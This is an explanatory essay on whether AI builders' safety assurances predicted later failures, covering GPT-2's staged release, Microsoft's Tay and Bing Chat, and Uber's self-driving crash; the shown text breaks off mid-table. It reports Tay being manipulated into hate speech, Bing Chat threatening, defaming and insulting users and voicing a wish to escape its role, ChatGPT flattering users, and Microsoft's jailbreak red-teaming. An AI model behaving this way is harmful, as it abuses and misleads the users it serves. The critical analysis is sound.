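# How well builders' confidence in their AI systems predicted later misbehavior

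## How to check a builder's assurance against what followed

A builder is the company or team that develops and releases an AI system, such as a chatbot, a self-driving car, a recommendation system or an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools). Builders usually tell the public something about how their systems will behave. An assurance is a builder's public statement that its system is safe, well behaved or adequately tested. It may appear in a launch post, in testimony to a legislature or in a system card, the document in which an AI company reports its tests of a model at release.

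Checking an assurance means comparing it with the system's later behavior. This is difficult because many assurances don't commit the builder to anything an outsider could count, the worst failures are rare, and the person checking already knows the outcome.

### What an assurance claims, and on what evidence

Some assurances are about how often a system will fail, such as fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers, or a harmful reply in fewer than one in ten thousand conversations. A reader can measure how far off such a claim was if the builder said what counts as a failure and out of how many trials.

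Other assurances are about a model's character, as when the builder calls it honest, helpful, or aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers and users intend. Good conversations can't prove such a claim, however many there are, and the builder can usually dismiss a single bad one as an exception. To check the claim, a reader first has to decide which behaviors would be surprising if it were true.

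A builder may also promise that safeguards will work, for example that a human driver will take over in time or that a sandbox (a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems and the internet) will contain an agent. If the promise was absolute, one failure disproves it. A builder who makes this promise is claiming both that the safeguard exists and that people use it. Raji and Dobbe (2024) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that managers at Uber could monitor the company's test drivers after the fact but rarely did.

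Builders usually base their assurances on some mixture of tests, user trials, the record of a similar product and expert judgment. A pre-release evaluation, meaning any test of the system's behavior before it reaches users, shows how the system handles the inputs that the testers thought to try. Problems arise when testers use those inputs in place of data they could not get. Raji and Dobbe give the example of IBM's Watson cancer adviser. Privacy law prevented access to patient records, so Watson's recommendations drew on medical guidelines and journal articles. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on the tool over five years, and the program closed before any physician trusted it enough to use it on actual patients.

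An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares their responses. It involves real users, but it covers only the trial period and the responses the company measures, so a harm that builds slowly, or that users enjoy, can look like a success. The record of a similar product provides a starting failure rate, though people then argue about how similar the two products are. Expert judgment can cover failures nobody has seen yet, but experts' estimates for the same machine may differ a thousandfold.

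### Four outcomes

Builders also issue warnings, and a fair count has to include them.

| | Serious failure followed | Little or no harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **The builder gave an assurance** | The claim was wrong, or it was a true claim about a small risk and the builder was unlucky | The claim was right, or use has so far been too light to test it |
| **The builder gave a warning** | The warning was right, and the question becomes why release went ahead | The warning was excessive, or precautions worked, or the harm came later |

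OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. OpenAI warned more about what people might do with the model than about what it might do unprompted, but this is an unusually well documented case of a builder predicting trouble and then looking for it. The company announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could extend a short opening into a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses its staff feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The company published only a much smaller version and added that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

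In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that language researchers reacted largely negatively to OpenAI withholding the model, and that the criticism included the charge that OpenAI did so only for publicity.

In May OpenAI adopted a schedule it called staged release, under which it would publish larger versions one at a time and pause between them to watch for harm. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. In August it also said that a finding by one of its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million version, might change its plan to publish the full model. Neither stopped the release, and in November OpenAI published the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

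That finding covers nine months in which the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, because OpenAI released the full model the same day it reported the finding. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen text) to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. The capability that worried OpenAI was therefore real, but no widespread use of it came to light.

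A warning that gives no date by which the harm should appear is as hard to score as a claim about character. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is an example. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had also staged the release of a language model there, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the intent was admirable but the fanfare might not have been warranted. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time of the decision. Looking back, Clark compared it to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Clark's defense is reasonable, but it could be used to defend almost any warning.

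### Why incident records give no success rate

The rate at which assurances hold is the number that held divided by the number that builders gave. Incident databases and published collections of AI failures contain neither figure because they gather failures. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), published by the American nonprofit research organization MITRE, presents five types of failure and points to 40 more stories of things gone wrong. Raji and Dobbe chose each of their cases to fit a known category of safety problem. These choices suit the purpose of both works, which is to learn from accidents.

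A database of failures can't show how often builders' assurances held, because it leaves out the systems that didn't fail. Suppose it lists 40 systems that failed after their builders vouched for them. If builders vouched for 50 systems in all, 20% of the assurances held, but if they vouched for 2,000, 98% did. Entries also seldom record what the builder said beforehand, so a reader usually can't tell whether a failure followed an assurance or a warning. The record is further skewed because reporters and researchers watch a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users far more closely than a hospital's scheduling program.

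A researcher who wanted to know how often assurances prove wrong would have to list them as builders make them and follow every one, including the many after which nothing newsworthy happens. Builders could make this easy by putting numbers on their expectations, as OpenAI has done in forecasting how often its models would misbehave. Cases of failure alone can't give that rate, but they can show how a wrong assurance came about and what the builder knew when giving it.

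### What a clean record proves

Many assurances rest on tests in which nothing went wrong. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, and ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/*n*.

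Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for *n* above 30 to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. The approximation is very good for large *n*. For 13,000 clean results in medical testing, *The First Positive* gives the exact bound as 2.9954/13,000.

If testers hold 3,000 conversations with a chatbot and see no dangerous reply, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 will contain one. But if the public holds ten million conversations a day, that result is compatible with as many as 10,000 dangerous conversations daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million test conversations without a dangerous reply.

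Even this overstates what the testers know, because it assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Running the same 30 prompts a hundred times each is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. If the testers were polite, brief and calm, they have learned little about how the system behaves with users who are rude, long-winded and upset. Once the builder updates the model, the old count describes only the previous version.

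Driving has better statistics, since governments count road deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND, examined how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Its benchmark was the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Just to show that they were probably no deadlier than human drivers, the cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death, a distance calculated by dividing three by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

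Showing that they are safer takes much longer. Suppose the cars' true death rate λ is 20% below the human rate λ₀. The miles required are

*n* = λ × [(*z*₁ + *z*₂) / (λ₀ − λ)]²

where *z*₁ = 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and *z*₂ = 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The answer is a little over 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet. (With only an even chance of detection, the figure drops to 5 billion.) The gap λ₀ − λ enters as a square in the denominator, so modest improvements are the hardest to prove: for cars 5% safer than human drivers, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. It is worth noticing what the evidence would consist of. Over 11.3 billion miles the safer cars would kill about 99 people, against some 124 at the human rate.

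Less serious harms are more common, so they are easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles of driving for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. A robotaxi company such as Waymo can therefore tell whether its cars reduce injuries long before it can tell whether they reduce deaths.

One objection to this arithmetic is that it ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that no one would develop such a vehicle without good grounds for confidence beforehand, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to those grounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that when no failure has yet occurred, an analyst should use all the available information rather than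 fall back on a cautious upper bound. This seems right as statistics, but it leaves an outsider with much the same difficulty. Confidence after the test now depends heavily on confidence before it, as the mailing-list post grants, and the builder holds the grounds for that earlier confidence.

### Official and working-level confidence: the Space Shuttle

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, a short document from 1986, describes what can go wrong with a builder's prior confidence. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote it as a member of the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, and it became an appendix to the commission's report. Challenger had broken up soon after launch that January, killing its crew of seven. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers,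 to 1 in 100,000, among management. At management's figure, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

Estimates for the main engines alone varied about as widely. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. NASA management, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

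Feynman based his estimates on past failures. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or 1 in 25. Because this count included early failures of new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care could bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The engines had suffered about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half of that time. Feynman guessed that there would be one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which at 500 seconds a mission comes to 1 in 500 per engine per flight.

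Managers relied heavily on the 24 successful flights before Challenger's last, but 24 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of about 12%. On some of those flights, hot gas had also eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the design was not working as expected.

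A builder who can redefine failure can maintain an assurance despite a great deal of contrary evidence. This also happened with cracks in the engines' turbine blades. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

The same appendix is much more favorable about the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as if they were suspicious customers, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. NASA's confidence in the software was therefore based on deliberate attempts to break it, while in another program the agency was confident because the product had not failed yet.

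Feynman offered two explanations for management's estimate that 1 Shuttle flight in 100,000 would be lost. Officials may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the number because they and their engineers hardly communicated. The public could not tell which was true. The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011 and lost two orbiters, about 1 flight in 68, which was closer to the engineers' estimate than to management's.

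### Judging after the fact

Feynman knew by then which part had failed. People who read a company's old emails after a scandal also know what went wrong when they look for internal signals, meaning information inside the company that pointed to the problem before or during the failure. Knowing the outcome changes how such information looks. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that opened research on the subject, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

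In one experiment, students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence saying how the event ended, which was false for most of them. Among English-speaking students, those who weren't given an ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those told that the British had won said the facts had pointed to a 57% chance. In all 24 comparisons across the accounts, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

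Their view of the evidence also shifted. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, Hebrew-speaking students rated this detail 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, a memo expressing worry in a company's files may seem more important to readers who already know about an accident.

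In the second experiment, students had to answer as if they did not know the ending, but they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. In the third, students had to guess the answers of others who had not heard the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. Most readers of a corporate post-mortem face that third task, since they are asking what other people should have seen.

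Hindsight bias is well known, but its size is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the original study's second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues of 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference, and only a small effect of 0.12 when it pooled all the comparisons. The other failed replication reports its result in almost the same words as Seda's and may use the same sample. However, a large literature using other methods supports the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports it in a wide variety of experimental and real settings, and adds that warning people about it has no discernible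 effect. Helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might help.

Reconstructing an internal signal means finding out when it arrived, who read it, and how many similar alarms the same people had received that came to nothing. Some of Feynman's evidence is weaker by this test. The engineers' estimates of the odds of a main engine failure seem to come from interviews after the accident, so some of their pessimism may be hindsight. The rocket failures and eroded seals are stronger evidence because they were on record before Challenger launched.

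## Microsoft's chatbots: Tay in 2016 and Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft has twice had to rein in a chatbot within days of releasing it. Tay, which ran on Twitter in March 2016, was posting racist messages by the end of its first day. Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, insulted and threatened some of its first users. Both times the company said it had prepared carefully, and there is reason to believe it. But before Bing Chat's release, users had already complained to Microsoft about the behavior that later caused the scandal. No one has shown that Microsoft received similar complaints before it released Tay.

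### Tay and the record of XiaoIce

Microsoft made only modest claims about Tay when it launched the chatbot on March 23, 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay's purpose was to "experiment with and conduct research on conversational understanding", a phrase Motherboard later quoted. Microsoft did not explain its preparations until March 25, when Tay was already offline and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology titled *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The preparations included stress tests, filters and extensive user studies, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

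Tay based its replies partly on what people on Twitter wrote to it, so users could change how it talked to others. Its "repeat after me" function also let anyone make it post a sentence of their choosing. Most accounts blame users of /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan notorious for extremist posts, for feeding it slurs this way. TechYes reports that Tay at first repeated such lines and later began to produce anti-feminist and pro-Nazi statements. Business Insider found that within 24 hours it had posted admiration for Hitler and hatred of Jews and Mexicans. Microsoft shut it down less than a day after launch.

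Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee did not say what the oversight was, as Fortune (2016) noted. eWeek reports that Tay both copied slurs and composed its own. If the oversight was the repeat function, that would explain only the copied slurs. The composed ones probably resulted from the decision to let a chatbot learn from strangers in public, which is a much broader fault than an oversight about one specific attack.

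Microsoft also had the precedent of XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014, which some 40 million people were using by the time of Tay. Lee wrote that this success had led the company to wonder whether such a chatbot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". Microsoft had therefore noticed that the two audiences differed, but from Lee's account it seems to have thought less about whether Americans would attack Tay than about whether they would like it. Business Insider read the apology as saying that the team did not anticipate the attack because XiaoIce had never suffered one.

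The difference between the audiences mattered a great deal. Santa Clara University's *A tale of two chatbots* describes people turning to XiaoIce after losing a job or a partner, and often telling it "I love you". These users also lived under heavy censorship, where posting extremist politics could get them into trouble. Tay's users could write to it anonymously and in public, so anyone who got it to post something vile had an audience for the joke. BBC's *Tay* compared the temptation to teaching a Furby, a talking toy, to swear. User studies would have done little to reveal this difference, since people who agree to take part in a company's study seldom set out to wreck the product.

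Even if none of XiaoIce's 40 million users had ever made it abusive, that record would only have limited the estimated risk from similar users acting independently. By the rule of three, the chance that any one such user would make it abusive would be under 1 in 13 million. Tay's attackers acted together, and once one of them found a trick that worked, the rest could copy it within minutes.

No one has produced a memo or complaint showing that Microsoft's staff expected the attack. They had general reasons to worry because abuse on Twitter was common knowledge. A tester told to behave like a 4chan user might have found the repeat function quickly, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent, and the company eventually replaced Tay with another chatbot, Zo.

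### What Microsoft said about testing Bing Chat

By 2023 Microsoft's executives were presenting Tay as a lesson learned. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that after Tay the company "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the fullest assurance, writing in a blog post shortly before Bing Chat's launch that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms, built "bespoke measurement pipelines" and worked on ways to reduce them. He added that much of this work "was without precedent" (quoted in Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*).

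Neither executive gave a number that an outsider could check. Microsoft warned that Bing Chat would get some facts wrong, but not that it might become hostile to its users.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), last updated that April, describes the tests in more detail. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, began in late summer 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI first attacked GPT-4, the OpenAI model underlying Bing Chat, without any added safeguards. Microsoft's testers tried to get it to produce bomb-making instructions, plans for robbing a bank and poems in praise of Stalin. Experts then red-teamed Bing Chat itself over many rounds, and other testers looked for faults without attacking it.

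To measure how often harmful content appeared, Microsoft simulated conversations:

1. Staff wrote templates for conversations that might lead to various kinds of harmful content.
2. A second chatbot used the templates to play the part of a user talking to Bing Chat.
3. GPT-4 labeled the resulting conversations as harmful or not, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with people's.
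4. Staff turned the labels into a score for how well Bing Chat avoided harmful content.

This was serious work for its time, though Microsoft gave no scores when it described the method. The document lists three harms that the company measured: harmful content, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and claims that the search results did not support. These categories fit cases where a user tries to get something forbidden from the chatbot, or asks an ordinary question and gets a false answer. They poorly fit cases where the chatbot picks a quarrel with its user, although a broad enough definition of harmful content would include them.

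Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote on Twitter after the launch that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the standard responsible-AI issues, and that the hostility was a surprise. He explained that Microsoft had tested the model by having it attack itself, but that in the attacker's role it was less creative than real users and "very nice by default". A polite simulated user was unlikely to start the kind of arguments that real users soon did.

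### Insults, threats and a limit on turns

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to people on a waiting list on February 7, 2023. Within about a week, Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, had a long conversation in which the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, declared its love for Roose and insisted that Roose was not happily married. It also wrote that it wanted to escape its role as a search engine. Arab News' *Is Bing too belligerent?* (2023), a report by the Associated Press (AP), describes a conversation in which Bing Chat denied its past mistakes and threatened to expose the AP's reporter for spreading falsehoods. It then compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and said it had evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

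Some users met this behavior without trying to provoke it. In *AI #1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples, including a hostile exchange that began when a user asked where *Avatar 2* was showing nearby. Users quoted by NDTV said that Bing Chat had insisted the year was 2022 and had told someone who doubted it that they had "not been a good user". Others reported getting a racist joke and advice on hacking a Facebook account. Red-teaming is meant to catch failures like these last two, so at least some of the failures were of a kind the tests had covered.

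How often any of this happened is unknown. Microsoft published one figure that week, which Search Engine Roundtable reported: 71% of ratings for the new AI answers were a thumbs up. A rating of this kind can show that people like a product, but it is a poor guide to rare and serious failures. If one conversation in a thousand ended in threats, the percentage would barely move. (OpenAI ran into a different weakness of user approval in 2025, when an update to its model GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people.)

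Microsoft responded in a February 15 post, *The new Bing & Edge*, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or "be prompted/provoked" into replies outside its "designed tone". It said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which questions it was answering, and because the model sometimes adopted the user's tone, as TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* also reported. The company added that people were using the chatbot for general exploration and entertainment, which it "didn't fully envision".

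Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the AP that treating the failures as a matter of tone was disingenuous. He said the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

Two days after its post, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns each and 50 turns a day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. B&T's *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot* quotes the company again explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. The next week Microsoft raised the limit to six turns and said it intended to go higher. By then Bing Chat was also responding to questions about its feelings or the name Sydney by saying that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Parakhin said restarting conversations after a set number of messages was the fastest fix, not the best one.

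### Complaints from the tests in India

On February 20, 2023, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, drew attention to a thread on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had started it on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Gupta wrote that the chatbot became rude after it was compared with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that no one would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply that reads in part, "I do not learn or change from your feedback." Another forum user thought the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

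Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, but they closely resemble the replies Roose and others got three months later. Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of the AI industry, at first suspected a hoax but then concluded that it wasn't one. Gupta's exchange had turned into an argument, and many of the worst replies after the launch also came during arguments.

Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. It told Digital Trends that it had begun testing Sydney, a chat feature based on earlier models, "more than a year ago". In a later statement, it said that testing had begun in India in late 2020 and that what it learned there had helped to inform the new product.

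Parakhin gave a different account, writing on February 19 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". After the thread came to light, Parakhin acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. The first claim looks like an honest mistake, since it would have been foolish to deny a known public complaint. But a senior executive was still treating a year of trials as free of such complaints when they were not.

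One thread deserves limited weight, because Microsoft's forums received complaints about every product the company sold, and hindsight bias makes this one look more conspicuous than it was in November 2022. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but faults them for ignoring the well-known tendency of chatbots to misbehave. If the thread were the only evidence, the fair conclusion would be that Microsoft had a poor system for collecting feedback from its trials.

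### The safety board

There was more evidence, though much of it came out later. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. In its submission for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that it had established the board's processes in 2021, "well ahead of regulation", and had used them for GPT-4.

Roose (2024) reported the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a version of Bing in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

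Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed itself, and Shaw said that Bing had run "a small flight" (a trial with a limited share of users) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but gave its approval later.

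Roose treats this as confirmation of Kokotajlo's allegations, but Shaw's second statement confirms only that the trial used an early GPT-4 and that no review came first. It does not mention strange behavior, so the claim that complaints alerted the board still rests on Kokotajlo, who was repeating what colleagues had said. The timing has some support. In December 2022, two months before the launch, an OpenAI employee asked Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board of directors, about "the breach" in India. The word "breach" suggests that at least some staff were worried about the missing review. It is harder to tell whether they were also worried about the chatbot's behavior.

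It is also unclear which model wrote the replies that Gupta posted. Parakhin said that Sydney first ran on one of Microsoft's own models and was gradually moved to OpenAI's best, so Gupta may have been talking to the early GPT-4 or to something older. If it was an older model, Microsoft could reasonably say that its faults prove little about a newer one. But the complaint was evidently worth following up, since the newer model showed the same fault under the same name.

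The most direct warning came from OpenAI, which supplied the model and told Microsoft before Bing Chat's release that it might give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Digital Trends. The Journal's unnamed sources said OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly because this version of GPT-4 needed further training. If that is right, OpenAI had predicted the problem much as users later described it. The story deserves some caution because people close to either company might have had reasons to shift blame.

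Microsoft did hold the product back for a while, but evidently because of false answers, which it was measuring. Jordi Ribas, who ran the engineering side of Bing, told the AP that the company had received OpenAI's latest technology more than a year before the launch and had judged it too inaccurate for search. Ribas said that even in November 2022 it "still was not at the level that we needed".

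### Whether long conversations explain the failure

In the April version of its document on the new Bing, Microsoft wrote that it had learned about "conversational drift" during the public preview. By this account, its tests had covered short conversations and so missed the problems that arose in long ones.

Parakhin's tweets give the claim some support. Most people used the chatbot for one to three turns, so a year of trials could have included very few long sessions. Parakhin also explained why long sessions might go wrong. A language model continues text, and after many turns Bing Chat could lose track of which lines were its own and which were the user's. A model that is continuing an argument will most likely produce more argument, so a user who kept writing rude or strange things could make the chatbot rude. This fits the conversations with Roose and the AP, which were both long and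 got worse as they went on.

The long-session explanation fits other evidence less well. The AP also got defensive replies after a handful of questions about Bing Chat's past mistakes, far fewer than 15. The exchange about *Avatar 2* began with a routine search. ChatGPT had been open to the public since November and was far less likely to insult people, usually because it declined to engage or dodged the question. Narayanan concluded that OpenAI had put effective guardrails on its product and that Microsoft's lacked them, and he found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft would have removed them. Long sessions alone can't explain the difference between the two chatbots, whether Microsoft removed the guardrails or never had them.

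Gupta's complaint is awkward for Microsoft whether the conversation was long or short. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* says the complaints from India came after long conversations. If Gupta's conversation was long, the trial had already produced an example of the drift that Microsoft said it discovered in February. If it was short, length was not the main cause of the chatbot's misbehavior.

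Any fall in hostile replies after Microsoft limited the number of turns wouldn't show that long conversations were the main cause, because Microsoft changed other things in the same weeks, including how the chatbot responded to questions about itself. The most likely explanation is that the model had too little training in how to behave when challenged, and that long or heated conversations gave this fault more chances to appear. If so, Microsoft was right that length made the problem worse, but wrong to offer it as the main explanation.

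### An untested attack and an unheeded complaint

Microsoft was confident in Tay because its chatbot XiaoIce had pleased tens of millions of people in China. It wrongly assumed that Americans on Twitter would treat a chatbot the way XiaoIce's users did. More hostile testers could have exposed this mistake before launch, and nothing made public since suggests that anyone inside the company had warned of it.

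Parakhin relied on a record for Bing Chat that only seemed good. Microsoft had tested the chatbot on real users for a long time, as one might recommend after Tay, but at least two of those users had complained in writing. More red-teaming would have helped here too, as would telling the support desk about the trial and showing the model to the safety board before testing it on users in India.

Microsoft's executives defended the timing of the release by pointing to the limits of lab testing. Scott told Roose that such behavior would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing, told Axios that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" and have to test it with people, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The trial in India partly supports them,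 since a user, and apparently none of Microsoft's testers, first reported the fault in public. But Gupta's post had been on Microsoft's website for more than two months when Scott and Mehdi made this argument.

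## Self-driving cars at Uber and Cruise

Self-driving cars can do more harm than chatbots when they fail in public trials. An Uber test car killed someone in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a San Francisco company controlled by General Motors (GM), dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet.

Uber had given the public little to judge its cars by except a general promise that they would make the roads safer. Cruise had data that provided decent evidence that its cars had fewer minor collisions than human drivers, but the company spoke as if the data proved the cars were safe.

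### Uber's explanation of the red lights

Uber launched a trial of self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on December 14, 2016. Almost at once, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of them running a red light. Worland (2016), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco*, reported that Uber blamed and suspended the person behind the wheel. According to Futurism's *Uber’s Self Driving Cars Are Running Red Lights, Uber’s Blaming “Human Error”*, the company added that this human error was why it believed in "making the roads safer by building self-driving Ubers". A witness also described an Uber lurching into an intersection against the light and nearly hitting the car the witness was riding in.

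Uber was using a failure in its own trial to argue for its product. Two months later, the New York Times contradicted the company's explanation. Two anonymous employees and internal documents indicated that the cars' mapping software had failed to recognize at least six red lights (Morris, 2017, *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*). It isn't clear whether the people who wrote Uber's statement knew this in December, but the company had made a firm public claim about the cause within about a day, while it was still investigating.

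By the time the Times published its story, Uber had stopped the trial. It had refused to apply for a state testing permit, arguing that a car with a supervising driver did not need one, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the cars' registrations. Uber said it was still "100 percent committed to California" (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*). It moved the cars to Arizona, which had no process for reviewing the safety of such tests before they began.

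The dispute showed how much Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat. Uber cited that person's presence as the reason it didn't need a permit, relied on them to catch its software's mistakes, and blamed them when a car ran a red light.

### How the software classified Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV driven by Uber's software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account.

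The sensors worked, and radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software then had to classify her and predict her path, and the prediction depended heavily on the classification. It sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", and usually assigned a goal to each class. For example, it treated an object labeled as a vehicle as likely to continue along its lane. The software combined this goal with the object's previous positions to predict a path.

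Whenever Uber's software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's previous positions and tracked it as a new object. It treated anything labeled "other" as stationary. It also gave pedestrians no goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing elsewhere only if it consistently recognized the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

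| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
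| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

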